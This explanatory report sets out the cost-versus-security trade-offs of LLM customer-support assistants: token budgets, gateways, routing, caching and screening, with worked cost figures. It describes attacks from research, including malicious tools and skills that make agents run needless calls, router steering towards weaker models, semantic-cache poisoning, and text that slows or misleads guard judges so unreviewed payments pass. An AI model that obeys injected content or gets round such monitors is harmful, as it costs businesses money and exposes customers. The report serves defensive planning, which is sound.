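Some outsiders also use company chatbots for unrelated work, such as writing code, to avoid paying for a model themselves. *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), from CIO.com, warns that this raises bills and that every way of locking a chatbot down has drawbacks. A reply, *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), suggests that companies may do best to ignore the freeloaders and concentrate on serving customers. The shop's figures support this as long as such requests are few. At two cents each, 1,000 unrelated requests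 cost $20, the same as wrongly turning away four customers.

Reliable public figures are hard to find for what freeloaders have cost companies, or for the bills caused by deliberate denial-of-wallet attacks. Almost all the evidence on the deliberate attacks comes from experiments.

### Why a cap on each reply is not enough

Developers can usually cap the number of output tokens in a single model call. But one request can lead to many calls. If the assistant makes at most $n$ calls and each can write at most $M$ tokens, the only bound on its output is $nM$. With 20 calls, 16,384 tokens per call and an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, the output for one request can cost

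$$20 \times 16{,}384 \times \frac{\$10}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$3.28$$

which is 164 times the price of the shop's typical request.

Over 20 calls, the model would also reprocess about 3.1 million tokens of its own earlier output. At GPT-6.2 Sol's rates, this adds about $0.90 with perfect caching and $6.23 without caching, bringing the total cost of the request to between $4.18 and $9.50.

The shop's replies average 400 tokens, so it could set the cap at 1,000 and reduce the maximum output cost of 20 calls to 20 cents. However, Khan warns that the cap doesn't limit some models' hidden reasoning, which providers still bill for. Developers have to limit that reasoning through a separate setting.

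### Tools that prolong the exchange

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a malicious tool that prolongs its exchange with the assistant before returning the correct result. They tested six models on 464 tasks from two benchmarks, with a cap of 16,384 output tokens per call. In the most extreme case, average output per query rose 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255. At $10 per million tokens, the cost per query would rise from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents.

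The factor depends heavily on the length of the normal exchange. Another model, Seed-32B, wrote about 85,000 tokens under attack, but its factor was only 66 because it normally wrote about 1,300. For a company's budget, the absolute number of tokens matters more than the factor.

The assistant usually still completed the user's task during an attack. Depending on the model and benchmark, 76 to 96 percent of attacked queries produced both a long exchange and a correct result. Without an attack, the models completed 84 to 100 percent of the tasks. A company that checks only final answers would therefore notice little. A company that runs models on its own hardware might notice a slowdown, because harmless work on the same machines ran at about half its usual speed.

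Zhou and colleagues used a simulator with canned tool results. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) tested a similar threat with three commercial models in a working installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They installed a malicious skill that made the assistant take needless steps. The table compares an ordinary request with the most demanding version of the attack.

| Model | Ordinary request | Under attack | Increase in cost | Increase in input tokens |
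|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 times | 16.4 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 times | 2.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 times | 5.1 times |

Gemini and DeepSeek still returned the expected result. Claude did not, so that request cost a dollar and failed.

Most of the extra cost came from input. In its most expensive run, Gemini read about 219,000 tokens and wrote only 1,273, so a cap of 16,384 output tokens would never have taken effect. Around 91 percent of the input tokens came from the cache, and Dong and Lu applied list prices without a caching discount, so the dollar figures are upper bounds. Gemini's uncached input also rose about sixteenfold, so caching doesn't remove the problem.

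These increases are much smaller than the 658-fold increase, partly because they measure something else. Even an ordinary OpenClaw request includes between 13,000 and 61,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and history, so the tokens an attack adds are a smaller multiple of the original total. The models also wrote short scripts to do some of the extra work instead of generating all the text.

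Forcepoint, a security vendor, simulated a research assistant reading a poisoned source that keeps suggesting more topics to look up. Without a call budget, a depth limit or an automatic stop, the assistant made 500 tool calls costing $10, SC Media reports. With all three, it made one call costing $0.02. The $10 total follows from Forcepoint's own assumptions of two cents per call and a ceiling of 500 calls. The test also used a simulated lookup instead of a live website, and Forcepoint has not yet seen this attack in the real world.

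### What to watch instead of the text

Injection screens check for commands that override instructions, and policy screens check for forbidden content. A tool can prolong an exchange without using either. Zhou and colleagues tested a filter for unusual text, a prompt telling the model to monitor its own behaviour, and two safety classifiers that read the whole exchange. The filter was ineffective because the tool's messages were no more unusual than ordinary tool descriptions. The other methods flagged less than 3 percent of attacks. A judge of tool calls would probably allow the calls too, since the user asked for the tool's result. A monitor designed to detect waste might do better than the two classifiers, which were built to find unsafe content.

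Cost itself is a better signal of an attack. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran attacks in which a malicious tool returns inflated results that the software resends with every later call. The 69 attack sessions for which they had prices cost $0.82 on average and up to $3.40, while the most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost $0.025.

They recommend watching how large the context is, how fast it grows, how many calls the assistant has made and how much it has spent in total. Their growth detector compares the input $p_t$ of the next call with the previous input $p_{t-1}$ and the first input $p_1$. At the middle of its three settings, it stops the session if

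$$p_t - p_{t-1} > 10{,}000 \quad\text{or}\quad p_t - p_{t-1} > \max(3\,p_1,\ 2{,}000)$$

A session that starts with 1,000 tokens would therefore stop if a single step added more than 3,000. When Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks, their limits stopped all of them. The growth detector triggered first in 40, typically at the second or third call. Without the detector, most types of attack cost 4 to 15 times as much before the session stopped. An attacker who knows the rule can keep the growth slow, but then the limits on size, calls and spending apply. In seven sequences built to test this, the cost never exceeded 10.5 cents.

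The detector raised two false alarms in 1,050 harmless runs. If that rate held for all 999,000 harmless requests, the shop would wrongly stop about 1,900 customers a month, at a cost of $9,500. At $0.82 per attack, it would take more than 11,000 attacks a month to cost as much. The real rate would probably be lower, because both false alarms came from sessions with a very short first input, and the shop's system prompt makes every first input fairly long. Still, when the alarm goes off, the shop would do better to shorten the tool result than to end the conversation.

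Shortened results have to keep the facts that the task needs. On tasks that depended on earlier results, only 2 of 12 succeeded with each of two providers when those results were deleted. When ordinary code replaced the results with short summaries, 10 succeeded with one provider and 11 with the other. In a separate set of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21 to 36 percent more per session than deleting or summarising them.

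A model that checks for these attacks can itself become a target. *SHIELD* (2026) describes a defence that gives the checking model a tight token budget, which is easy to set because users never read its output. If the model reaches its limit, the software can treat the request as suspicious and keep it for later inspection.

### What each limit bounds

Each common limit covers only part of the bill.

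| Control | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Output-token cap | The text written in one call | The number of calls, and all input |
| Step limit | The number of calls in a run | The cost of each call |
| Recursion limit | How many levels deep agents can start other agents | How many agents each one starts |
| Session budget | The cost of one conversation or task | The number of sessions |
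| Customer budget | One customer's spending over a day or month | The number of accounts |
| Rate limit | Requests or tokens per minute | Steady spending over a long time |
| Stop on unusual growth | How long a fast-growing session continues | Slow growth |
| Total budget | The whole bill | Which customers get served before the money runs out |

A recursion limit of three levels still allows one request to create 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 additional agents if each agent can start four others. Rate limits can also miss rising costs. SC Media quotes an OWASP example in which the cost per turn climbs from $0.001 to about $0.50 by turn 100, though no single request exceeds its limit. If the cost rose linearly, the 100 turns would cost about $25.

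A total budget caps the bill, but an attacker can use it to take the assistant offline. The shop spends about $667 a day on its main model. If it set a daily limit of $1,000, about 100 requests at $3.28 each would use up the remaining $333, and the assistant would then refuse everyone. If the shop also limited each customer to $1 a day, the attacker would need more than 300 accounts. This works only if customers have to log in, because an anonymous visitor can return as a new customer.

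### Enforcing limits in a gateway

A company can enforce many of these limits in a gateway, a program that all its model calls pass through. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* describes a widely used gateway that lets administrators set budgets for the whole gateway or for a team, user, access key, model or agent. They can also combine time windows, for example $10 a day and $100 a month, so that heavy spending on one day doesn't use up the month's budget. The gateway can also run guardrails. LiteLLM's *Onyx Security* describes one that blocks prompt injection and can run before, during or after the model call.

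The gateway can also limit a single session. In an example from LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, an agent may make up to 25 model calls and spend up to $5 per session, and the gateway refuses calls beyond these limits. Every call in a session must carry the same session ID so that the gateway can count them together. The shop's own software should set this ID, because a customer who could choose it could start a new budget at any time.

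LiteLLM's session budget can overshoot slightly because the gateway adds the cost of a call only after the call has finished. In the sample error message, the session has spent $5.0032. Microsoft avoids this in TokenOps, its open-source system for controlling the cost of agent runs, by checking the worst case in advance. If $S$ is the amount spent so far, $B$ the budget, $i$ the number of input tokens in the next call and $M$ its output cap, the call may go ahead only if

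$$S + i\,r_{\text{in}} + M\,r_{\text{out}} \le B$$

where $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. This stops some calls that would have fitted within the budget, because most replies are much shorter than the cap. Khan's default method, which also reserves money before each call, set aside four to six times the actual cost.

Budgets are harder to enforce when several agents share them. In an early version of TokenOps, two agents shared a limit of $2, but each kept its own count, so together they could spend $4. Microsoft fixed this by making both use the same ledger. A shared count can still fail if two agents read the balance at the same moment and both make a call when there is only enough money for one. In Khan's tests, a counter with this flaw exceeded its budget in all 30 runs, while a counter that locked the balance during each update never did.

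A budget can also fail silently. LiteLLM stores spending in a database, and if the gateway runs without one, it ignores the overall budget and keeps serving requests, with only a warning at startup. LiteLLM suggests testing a budget by setting a tiny one and confirming that the gateway rejects the second request. A guardrail described in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* also fails open by default.

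A gateway that counts only model calls will miss what the agent spends through its tools. Logan Kelly of the software company Waxell describes an agent that ran up a bill with Amazon's cloud service by setting up its own computing infrastructure. Such a gateway would also miss the shop's refunds, which only the refund rule limits.

Someone also has to notice when spending rises, but Jyotika Singh of Forcepoint points out in SC Media that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and finance teams rarely review how agents work. Forcepoint recommends tracking spending by user, key and tool. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high* adds that unusual consumption is hard to detect with existing security measures because it can happen without an attacker.

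### Long tasks that a cap cuts off

Tight limits also stop legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues ran 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps under a limit of five consecutive tool turns, and the limit interrupted all of them at the sixth turn. In another test, only 13 of 24 tasks succeeded under a fixed budget of $0.10.

One remedy is to make the limit depend on how the session is going. When Zhang and colleagues applied the step limit only to sessions whose context was growing suspiciously, it interrupted none of the 60 workflows, though the spending limit still stopped seven. They also tried a budget that started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the task passed milestones. Ordinary software had to verify each milestone, because a model or a malicious tool could falsely report progress. With this budget, 22 of the 24 tasks succeeded.

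The flexible budget cost slightly more per task, 11.3 cents on average instead of 9.9. But far fewer tasks failed, so each success cost roughly 12 cents instead of 18. Zhang and colleagues did not test a fixed budget of 16 cents, so most of the gain may have come from the higher limit rather than from checking progress.

Microsoft's TokenOps tries to redirect a run before stopping it. When spending reaches about 80 percent of the budget, the software switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer from what it already has. In 27 trials, average spending fell from 6.8 to 1.4 cents per run, and the share of runs that finished within the budget rose from 67 to 96 percent. Microsoft compared TokenOps with having no controls at all, so these results don't show how much better it is than a simple cap. A run that finishes within the budget can also still give a wrong answer.

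People can grant exceptions too. LiteLLM lets an administrator raise a team member's budget until a set date, and Maxio's employees can ask for approval when they reach their limits. Customers can't wait for an administrator, but the shop could pass a conversation to its staff when the budget runs out.

The shop's figures support generous limits. Wrongly stopping a customer costs $5, so the shop would lose money by cutting off a real customer at 50 cents to save another dollar. A session budget of 50 cents is still 25 times the price of a typical request. If one harmless request in 10,000 reached that limit and the shop lost all of those customers, the limit would cost about $500 a month. Before enforcing it, the shop could check its logs to see how often harmless requests would reach it.

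### Making ordinary requests cheaper

Limits restrict the most expensive requests. To lower the average cost, a company can reuse stored answers or send easy requests to a cheaper model. The next section covers how both methods affect security.

Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, recommends semantic caching. Unlike prompt caching, it avoids the model call. The software converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the list with those of earlier questions. If an earlier question is similar enough, the customer gets its stored answer. If 10 percent of the shop's requests had a stored answer, the shop would save $2,000 a month, minus the cost of the comparisons.

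The developer has to decide how similar two questions must be to share an answer. "Can I return a kettle after 30 days?" and "Can I return a kettle after 60 days?" are nearly identical but may have different answers. A strict threshold avoids confusing them but finds fewer matches. The method suits questions with the same answer for everyone, such as opening hours, but not questions about a particular order.

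Model routing sends easy requests to a cheaper model. Microsoft describes two versions, one that predicts the difficulty in advance and one that tries the cheap model first. Suppose 60 percent of the shop's requests are easy and the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the main one. With perfect prediction, the average cost is

$$0.6 \times \$0.002 + 0.4 \times \$0.02 = \$0.0092$$

so the monthly bill falls from $20,000 to $9,200, plus the cost of predicting. If every request goes to the cheap model first and 40 percent move on to the main one, the average is $0.002 + 0.4 × $0.02 = $0.01, or $10,000 a month. The company also has to detect which of the cheap model's answers are inadequate.

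Poor answers can quickly cancel the saving. With perfect prediction, the shop saves $10,800, but it would lose the same amount if worse answers drove away 2,160 customers. That number equals only 0.36 percent of the 600,000 requests it sends to the cheaper model.

Falling prices also make routing less valuable. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, argues in IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* that companies worry less about using the best models for simple tasks because those models are becoming so cheap. Chris Talevi of Domino Data Lab disagrees and calls it "ridiculous" to use them for emails. Routing saves a lot at the prices the shop pays, but the saving would shrink to $1,080 a month if both models became ten times cheaper, while a lost customer would still cost $5.

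Microsoft points out that routing doesn't limit the worst-case cost. A model at a tenth of the price costs just as much if it gets stuck and makes ten times as many calls. Ramp doesn't let its employees use the most expensive models for certain tasks that repeat overnight, such as preparing a daily news briefing, where this could easily happen.

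## Where security and cost agree and where they conflict

Some measures make an assistant both safer and cheaper. An input check that refuses an attack before the main model starts saves tokens, and a step limit caps both the bill and the number of emails a hijacked assistant can send. Safe answers also tend to be short. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open coding model with different output limits. The model's score on ordinary tasks rose from 10.4 to 79.4 percent as the limit grew to about 4,000 tokens, but its security score peaked at 120 tokens, enough for a refusal.

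Many other ways to save money weaken protection, and a strict check can cost more than the attacks it stops. Suppose the shop switches to a more resistant main model, which follows 2 percent of the attacks that reach it instead of 20 percent. Without a screen, 20 of the month's 1,000 attacks now succeed and cost the shop $10,000.

### Cheaper models may resist attacks less well

Sending the easy 60 percent of requests to a model at a tenth of the price would save the shop $10,800 a month. But the router, the software that picks a model for each request, usually does so by predicting which one will give a good answer, and answer quality is a poor guide to security. Zhang and colleagues ranked 12 open models on security and on ordinary tasks. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B came first on security and ninth on ordinary tasks, while the much larger Qwen3.5-27B came ninth on security and fourth on ordinary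 tasks.

They also built a router, SCRouter, that predicts the two qualities separately. For a request $x$ and a possible choice of model and output limit $a$, it estimates the usefulness $U$ and security $S$ of the answer and combines them as

$$Q(x,a) = (1-w)\,U(x,a) + w\,S(x,a)$$

where $w$ is the estimated probability that the request is security-sensitive. It then weighs $Q$ against the price. The table compares SCRouter with three existing routers on a scale where 0 is a random choice and 100 is the best possible choice for every request.

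| Router | Security, familiar sources | Security, new sources | Ordinary tasks, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter (largest version) | 72.0 | 47.3 | 49.6 |
| R2-Router | 39.1 | 0.3 | 32.5 |
| RADAR (linear) | 27.4 | 19.9 | 38.3 |
| MIRT | 17.6 | −15.4 | 25.8 |

R2-Router did no better than chance on unfamiliar security requests, and MIRT did worse. SCRouter's performance also dropped, because it recognised 99.6 percent of security requests from familiar sources but only 74.2 percent from new ones. Most of these requests test for problems such as bias, toxic language and privacy leaks. Only 1,500 of about 19,000 concern jailbreaks or prompt injection, so the scores are weak evidence about injection in particular.

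Older routers sometimes sent harmful requests to the model least able to refuse them. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) found that three of the five routers tested sent only 4 to 10 percent of harmful prompts to the stronger model. In one pairing, all the attacks succeeded against the weaker model, while none or 60 percent succeeded against the stronger one, GPT-4o, depending on the type of attack. Two of those three routers also sent nearly all simple coding and arithmetic questions to the stronger model, which suggests that they routed by topic more than by difficulty.

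Attackers can also influence which model a router chooses. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that added text can steer a router towards a weaker model or a more expensive one. On 250 harmful prompts, the paper's weaker model failed 76 percent of the time and its stronger one 10.4 percent. Its detector caught all the known steering attacks tested, with an average false positive rate below 2.5 percent. At a rate of 2.5 percent, blocking every flagged request would cost the shop about $125,000 a month in lost customers, while sending flagged requests to the main model would cost at most $450.

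A router can do little about indirect injection, because it chooses a model before the assistant reads the content that contains the attack. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) calculated that on AgentDojo even a perfect router of this kind would reduce harm by at most two percentage points, partly because the best models already resisted nearly every attack in that data, leaving little harm to prevent. Using the safest model for everything can also mean more refusals of harmless requests. In a separate set of 44 chat models, the one with the least harm refused such requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

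The shop's net saving depends on how much more often the cheap model follows an attack than the main model does. If 600 of the 1,000 attacks go to the cheap model, each extra percentage point costs $3,000 a month. The main model follows 2 percent of attacks, and the saving disappears once the cheap model follows more than 5.6 percent. If attackers could steer all 1,000 attacks to the cheap model, the saving would disappear at about 4.2 percent. The shop can avoid most of this risk by giving the cheap model no refund or email tool and sending any request that needs one to the main model.

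### Stored answers and stored verdicts

A semantic cache gives a customer the stored answer to an earlier, similar question. If customers share the cache, an attacker can get the model to produce a harmful answer to a question that closely resembles one other customers are likely to ask, and the cache will then give them that answer. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that looser matching saves more model calls but also makes the cache reuse more answers and tool calls that don't fit the new question.

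In *LaCache*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that once an attacker had planted an answer, an undefended cache served it in response to other users' questions 80 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the attack. Using a model to screen questions for signs of attack stopped almost all attacks of one type but let 44 to 87 percent of the other three types through. The attacker controls every word of the planted question and can make it look ordinary.

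The attacker has less control over the reply, so LaCache checks that as well. When a new question $x$ matches a stored question $x'$, a small model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh reply. The software serves the stored reply only if

$$\text{sim}(x, x') \ge \tau_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{sim}(r_{20}(x),\, r_{20}(x')) \ge \tau_2$$

where sim measures similarity of meaning, $r_{20}$ is the first 20 tokens of a reply, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are thresholds. This cut the reuse of planted answers to between 0 and 14 percent. In the default configuration, the cache still answered 93 percent of harmless rephrased questions, although that fell to about 85 percent with another model for measuring similarity. LaCache kept 73 to 97 percent of the cache's savings, which for the shop would be $1,460 to $1,940 of the $2,000 a month.

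The defence is weaker against planted replies that begin correctly and turn harmful later, which succeeded in 17 percent of attempts. Liang and colleagues also exclude false answers that stay close in meaning to the true one. A reply that gives the returns period as 60 days instead of 30 could therefore pass, whether an attacker planted it or the cache confused two questions. The shop could prevent planting by storing only answers its staff have written or approved, but fewer questions would then match a stored answer.

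Storing the verdicts of checks can also save money, and it is safe when the verdict depends only on the text. For example, the shop can screen a product review once, when a customer posts it, instead of every time the assistant retrieves it. The shop needs to screen it again only if someone edits the review or the shop updates the screen. Verdicts on tool calls also depend on the conversation, so reusing them in another session isn't safe. If a judge approved a $40 refund because the customer asked for it, the same call in a later session needs a new check.

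### Context that a summary or a screen leaves out

Long conversations are expensive, so many assistants replace older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may omit a rule that the assistant still needs. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, added routine work, and then asked for something the rules forbade. No model broke a rule when it had the full conversation, but after one compaction the models broke rules in 30 percent of runs.

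The models broke 38 percent of the rules that the summary dropped and none of those it kept. As Chen reduced the summary's limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 percent and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. Violations rose most for rules specific to one company, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for rules against actions that many models refuse to take anyway, such as revealing secrets or deleting a production database.

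Reinserting the rules after each compaction is a cheap remedy. It took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Even if the shop added 47 tokens to every request at the full price of $2 per million, this would cost $94 a month. Rules in the system prompt didn't decay, because the software kept that prompt intact. A shop that puts its refund policy there is safe from this failure, but a customer's own instruction, such as "don't send anything to my old address", could still disappear. A judge that reads the same summary wouldn't receive the instruction either.

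Splitting a long text into segments for a screen can also hide evidence. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) points out that if an attacker spreads an instruction over several segments, none may contain enough evidence to raise an alarm, though the main model reads them all together. *LongGuard* (2026) deals with the opposite problem, where a small amount of harmful material gets lost because a screen reads a long text whole. Splitting the text helps in that case, at extra cost.

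Overlapping segments are a compromise between security and cost. If each 512-token segment overlaps half of the previous one, a 2,500-token page needs nine segments instead of five, which raises the price of checking it by 80 percent. With a 1 percent false positive rate per segment, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 4.9 percent to as much as 8.6 percent. An instruction spread across the whole page could still escape detection.

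### False alarms and slow checks

Guardrail products make very different trade-offs between catching attacks, leaving harmless text alone and answering quickly. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial filters, small classifiers and prompted language models on ten sets of prompts. The table gives F1 scores for one harmless set, mostly role-play requests, and one harmful set.

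| Guardrail | Score on harmless prompts | Score on harmful prompts | Average delay on attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.07 s |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.112 | 0.922 | 0.20 s |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.993 | 0.904 | 0.05 s |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.995 | 0.940 | 1.0 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step | 0.972 | 0.986 | 8.6 s |

If a set contains only one type of prompt and the guardrail classifies a share $r$ correctly, F1 equals $2r/(1+r)$. Bedrock's F1 of 0.112 therefore means it let through about 6 percent of the harmless prompts, and Azure's 0.010 means it caught about 0.5 percent of the harmful ones. Claude's reasoning caught the most attacks, but a check took 8.6 seconds, which few customers would wait.

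Kumar and colleagues conclude that no guardrail can be best on safety, usability and speed at once. Their results support this for the products available in early 2025, but don't show that it must always be true. Enkrypt AI's filter was faster than Guardrails AI's and scored higher on all ten test sets, so a company can sometimes improve all three by switching products. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI and the models they tested are old, so a buyer should repeat the comparison on its own traffic.

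An attacker may also trigger false alarms on purpose. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) showed in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* that a short, harmless-looking text could make Meta's Llama Guard 3 reject more than 97 percent of ordinary requests. The attacker first had to get the text into the template that a user's software adds to every message, which is hard. It is easier to put text that triggers alarms in a public product review. If the shop blocked the whole request whenever a retrieved review looked suspicious, one such review could stop the assistant from answering any question about the kettle. The shop can limit the damage by removing only the suspicious review.

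An attacker can slow down a judge that explains its reasoning. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, placed text on a test shopping site that made a judge write far longer analyses than necessary. Checks took 35 seconds per step instead of 1.3. When the researchers limited each check to 30 seconds, they had to either allow or block actions that had no verdict. Allowing them let the assistant submit an unreviewed payment. Blocking them stopped 34 of 55 actions, and the assistant completed three of ten tasks instead of five.

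The attack multiplied the judge's token use by 2.7 to 39, depending on the model. If the shop's judge wrote 39 times its usual 100 tokens, a check would cost about two cents, as much as the request it protects. A judge that returns a single token, like the first stage of Anthropic's auto mode, can't be made to write more. Keeping tool results away from the judge also removes the easiest place for an attacker to put text that triggers the extra output. If a refund check still times out, the shop can queue the refund for staff.

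### When to stop a request

Let $p$ be the probability that a request is an attack, given everything the check knows. Let $F$ be the cost of stopping a harmless request and $L$ the loss from a successful attack. If every attack that gets through succeeds, letting the request through costs $pL$ on average, while stopping it costs $(1-p)F$. Stopping is cheaper when

$$pL > (1-p)F \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+L}$$

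If $F$ is $5 and $L$ is $500, the shop should stop any request with more than about a 1 percent chance of being an attack. At that threshold, it would stop up to 99 harmless customers to prevent one attack.

But the main model resists most attacks. If it follows only a share $q$ of them, the average loss from letting one through is $qL$, and the rule becomes

$$p > \frac{F}{F+qL}$$

At 2 percent, the average loss is $10 and the threshold rises to 33 percent. A more resistant main model therefore needs a less strict screen. A company that upgrades its model but keeps the old threshold will keep turning away customers to prevent attacks that would mostly have failed.

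The threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. If the software rejects a tool call and the main model succeeds on a second try, a false alarm costs about $0.02 instead of $5. The threshold then drops to 0.2 percent, so a check on tool calls can be far stricter than one that turns customers away.

The probability in this formula is the chance that a request is an attack, not the classifier's score. When attacks are rare, a score of 0.9 may correspond to a much lower chance. To find that chance, the shop has to collect requests with similar scores from its own traffic and count how many were attacks.

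### Three set-ups compared

The shop can compare three options. The first has no screen. The second has one screen, which misses 5 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests. The third sends that screen's alarms to the judge, which clears most of the false ones but releases some attacks. Together, the two stages miss 10 percent of attacks and wrongly stop 0.05 percent of harmless requests.

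| Monthly cost | No screen | One screen | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the checks | $0 | $200 | $222 |
| Harmless customers stopped | $0 | $49,950 | $2,498 |
| Successful attacks | $10,000 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Total | $10,000 | about $50,650 | about $3,720 |

Using one screen costs five times as much as using none, and nearly all of that cost comes from false alarms. The totals don't subtract the savings from main-model calls avoided by blocking requests, which are at most about $220.

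The order follows from the stopping rule, which sets a threshold of 33 percent for the share of alarms that are real. The single screen's share is only 8.7 percent, while the two-stage setup's is 64 percent. The judge costs $22 a month because it reads only about 11,000 requests, and it prevents more than $47,000 in losses from customers leaving.

The order changes with the size of the loss and the number of attacks.

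| Attack rate | Loss per successful attack | No screen | One screen | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 | **$1,000** | $50,245 | $2,820 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 | **$2,000** | $50,250 | $2,920 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $10,000 | $50,650 | **$3,720** |
| 1 in 100 | $500 | $100,000 | $54,700 | **$12,710** |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 | $55,150 | **$12,720** |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | **$100,150** | $102,720 |

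At one attack per 1,000 requests, having no screen is cheapest until a successful attack costs about $150. From there up to about $47,000, using the screen and the judge together is cheapest. Above that, the extra attacks the judge releases cost more than the customers it saves. The screen alone is cheaper than no screen once the loss exceeds about $2,640, but a shop that can afford the judge would have little reason to leave it out at that level of loss.

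Cheaper false alarms also change which option costs less. If each false alarm cost two cents, for example because the model only had to retry a tool call, one screen would cost about $900 a month and two stages about $1,230. These figures assume that retrying doesn't make an attack more likely to succeed.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The tables assume a fixed number of attacks, but attackers may try again when they fail. If each attempt is independent, an attacker needs an average of 50 attempts to succeed with no screen and 500 with two-stage screening. An attacker who automates the attempts might not care about the difference. If 20 attackers a month each kept trying until they succeeded once, the shop would lose $10,000 in all three set-ups, and the screens would only add to the cost.

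A screen is more effective against persistent attackers if the shop suspends accounts that repeatedly set it off. With two stages and a limit of five alarms, an attacker whose attempts were independent would have about a 1 percent chance of succeeding before being suspended. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, a harmless customer would almost never reach the limit.

The shop's estimate could also miss rare, very large losses. Suppose one successful attack in 1,000 costs $500,000 and the rest cost $500. The average loss is then about $1,000, twice the shop's estimate. Without a screen, 240 attacks succeed in a year, and there is a 21 percent chance that at least one of them costs $500,000. In most years the shop would record only $500 losses, and its estimate would seem correct.

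With two stages, the yearly chance of a $500,000 loss falls to 2.4 percent. The expected loss is then about $12,000 a year, which understates the danger if losing $500,000 would close the business. Limiting what the tools can do, such as by capping refunds or blocking access to other customers' records, removes the largest losses whatever the miss rate, so it is a better defense against them than more accurate screening.

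### Who pays for the checks

A company that pays for every check has a reason to run fewer of them. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra tokens that auto mode's judge uses. Those users no longer save money by switching the judge off, although they may still pay for it indirectly through their subscriptions.

Businesses that use Claude Enterprise, the API or another company's cloud were not included. Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for them and drop the charge "in the coming month". According to an October 22 update, the Enterprise default was still to come, but the update did not mention the charge. Business customers may therefore still be paying for the judge, and their bills would show whether they are.

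The cost of a successful attack may also fall on someone else. Suppose a leaked address costs the shop $50 in complaints and the customer $500 in harm. If every attack that got through succeeded, a shop that counted only its own loss would block any request with more than a 9 percent chance of being an attack. If it also counted the customer's loss, the threshold would fall to 0.9 percent. Compensation claims and fines push the shop towards the lower threshold.

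Small businesses can rarely afford someone to build and tune the checks. *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that lets them set up a support chatbot without writing code. Many businesses share the platform, which runs on inexpensive machines at several sites. The researchers chose two defences that need no model training: a guard prompt, which instructs the model to recognise and refuse attempts to override its rules, and GenTel-Shield, a ready-made detector that scans text before it reaches the model.

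They tested both on a chatbot for an Australian retailer, All Table Sports, using 250 harmless customer questions and 250 known attacks.

| Defence | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4–1.2% | 0 of 250 |
| Detector | 81.6% | 1 of 250 |
| Guard prompt | 99.6–100% | 0 of 250 |
| Both | 100% | 1 of 250 |

For two of the three models tested, adding the detector to the guard prompt caught no further attacks and produced one false alarm. For the third, it caught one more attack. The false-alarm counts follow from the reported precision, the share of alarms that were real. The guard prompt added 3 to 7 percent to response times on the platform, and 350 extra tokens per request would cost the shop $700 a month at full price or $35 if read from the cache.

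Xie and colleagues refined the guard prompt by hand against known attack patterns, and they warn that it may work less well on new attacks or in another business. The detector caught fewer attacks but needed no tuning and performed identically with all three models. But its false alarms alone, at a rate of 0.4 percent, would cost the shop about $20,000 a month in lost customers, twice what it loses to attacks when it has no screen.

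Sharing a platform makes tuning a guard prompt affordable. A retailer with 2,000 conversations a month, and otherwise the same figures as the shop, would lose about $20 a month to attacks. If the tuning took $2,000 of an engineer's time, a retailer paying for it alone would need more than eight years to recover the cost. If 200 businesses could use the same prompt and split the cost, each would pay $10.
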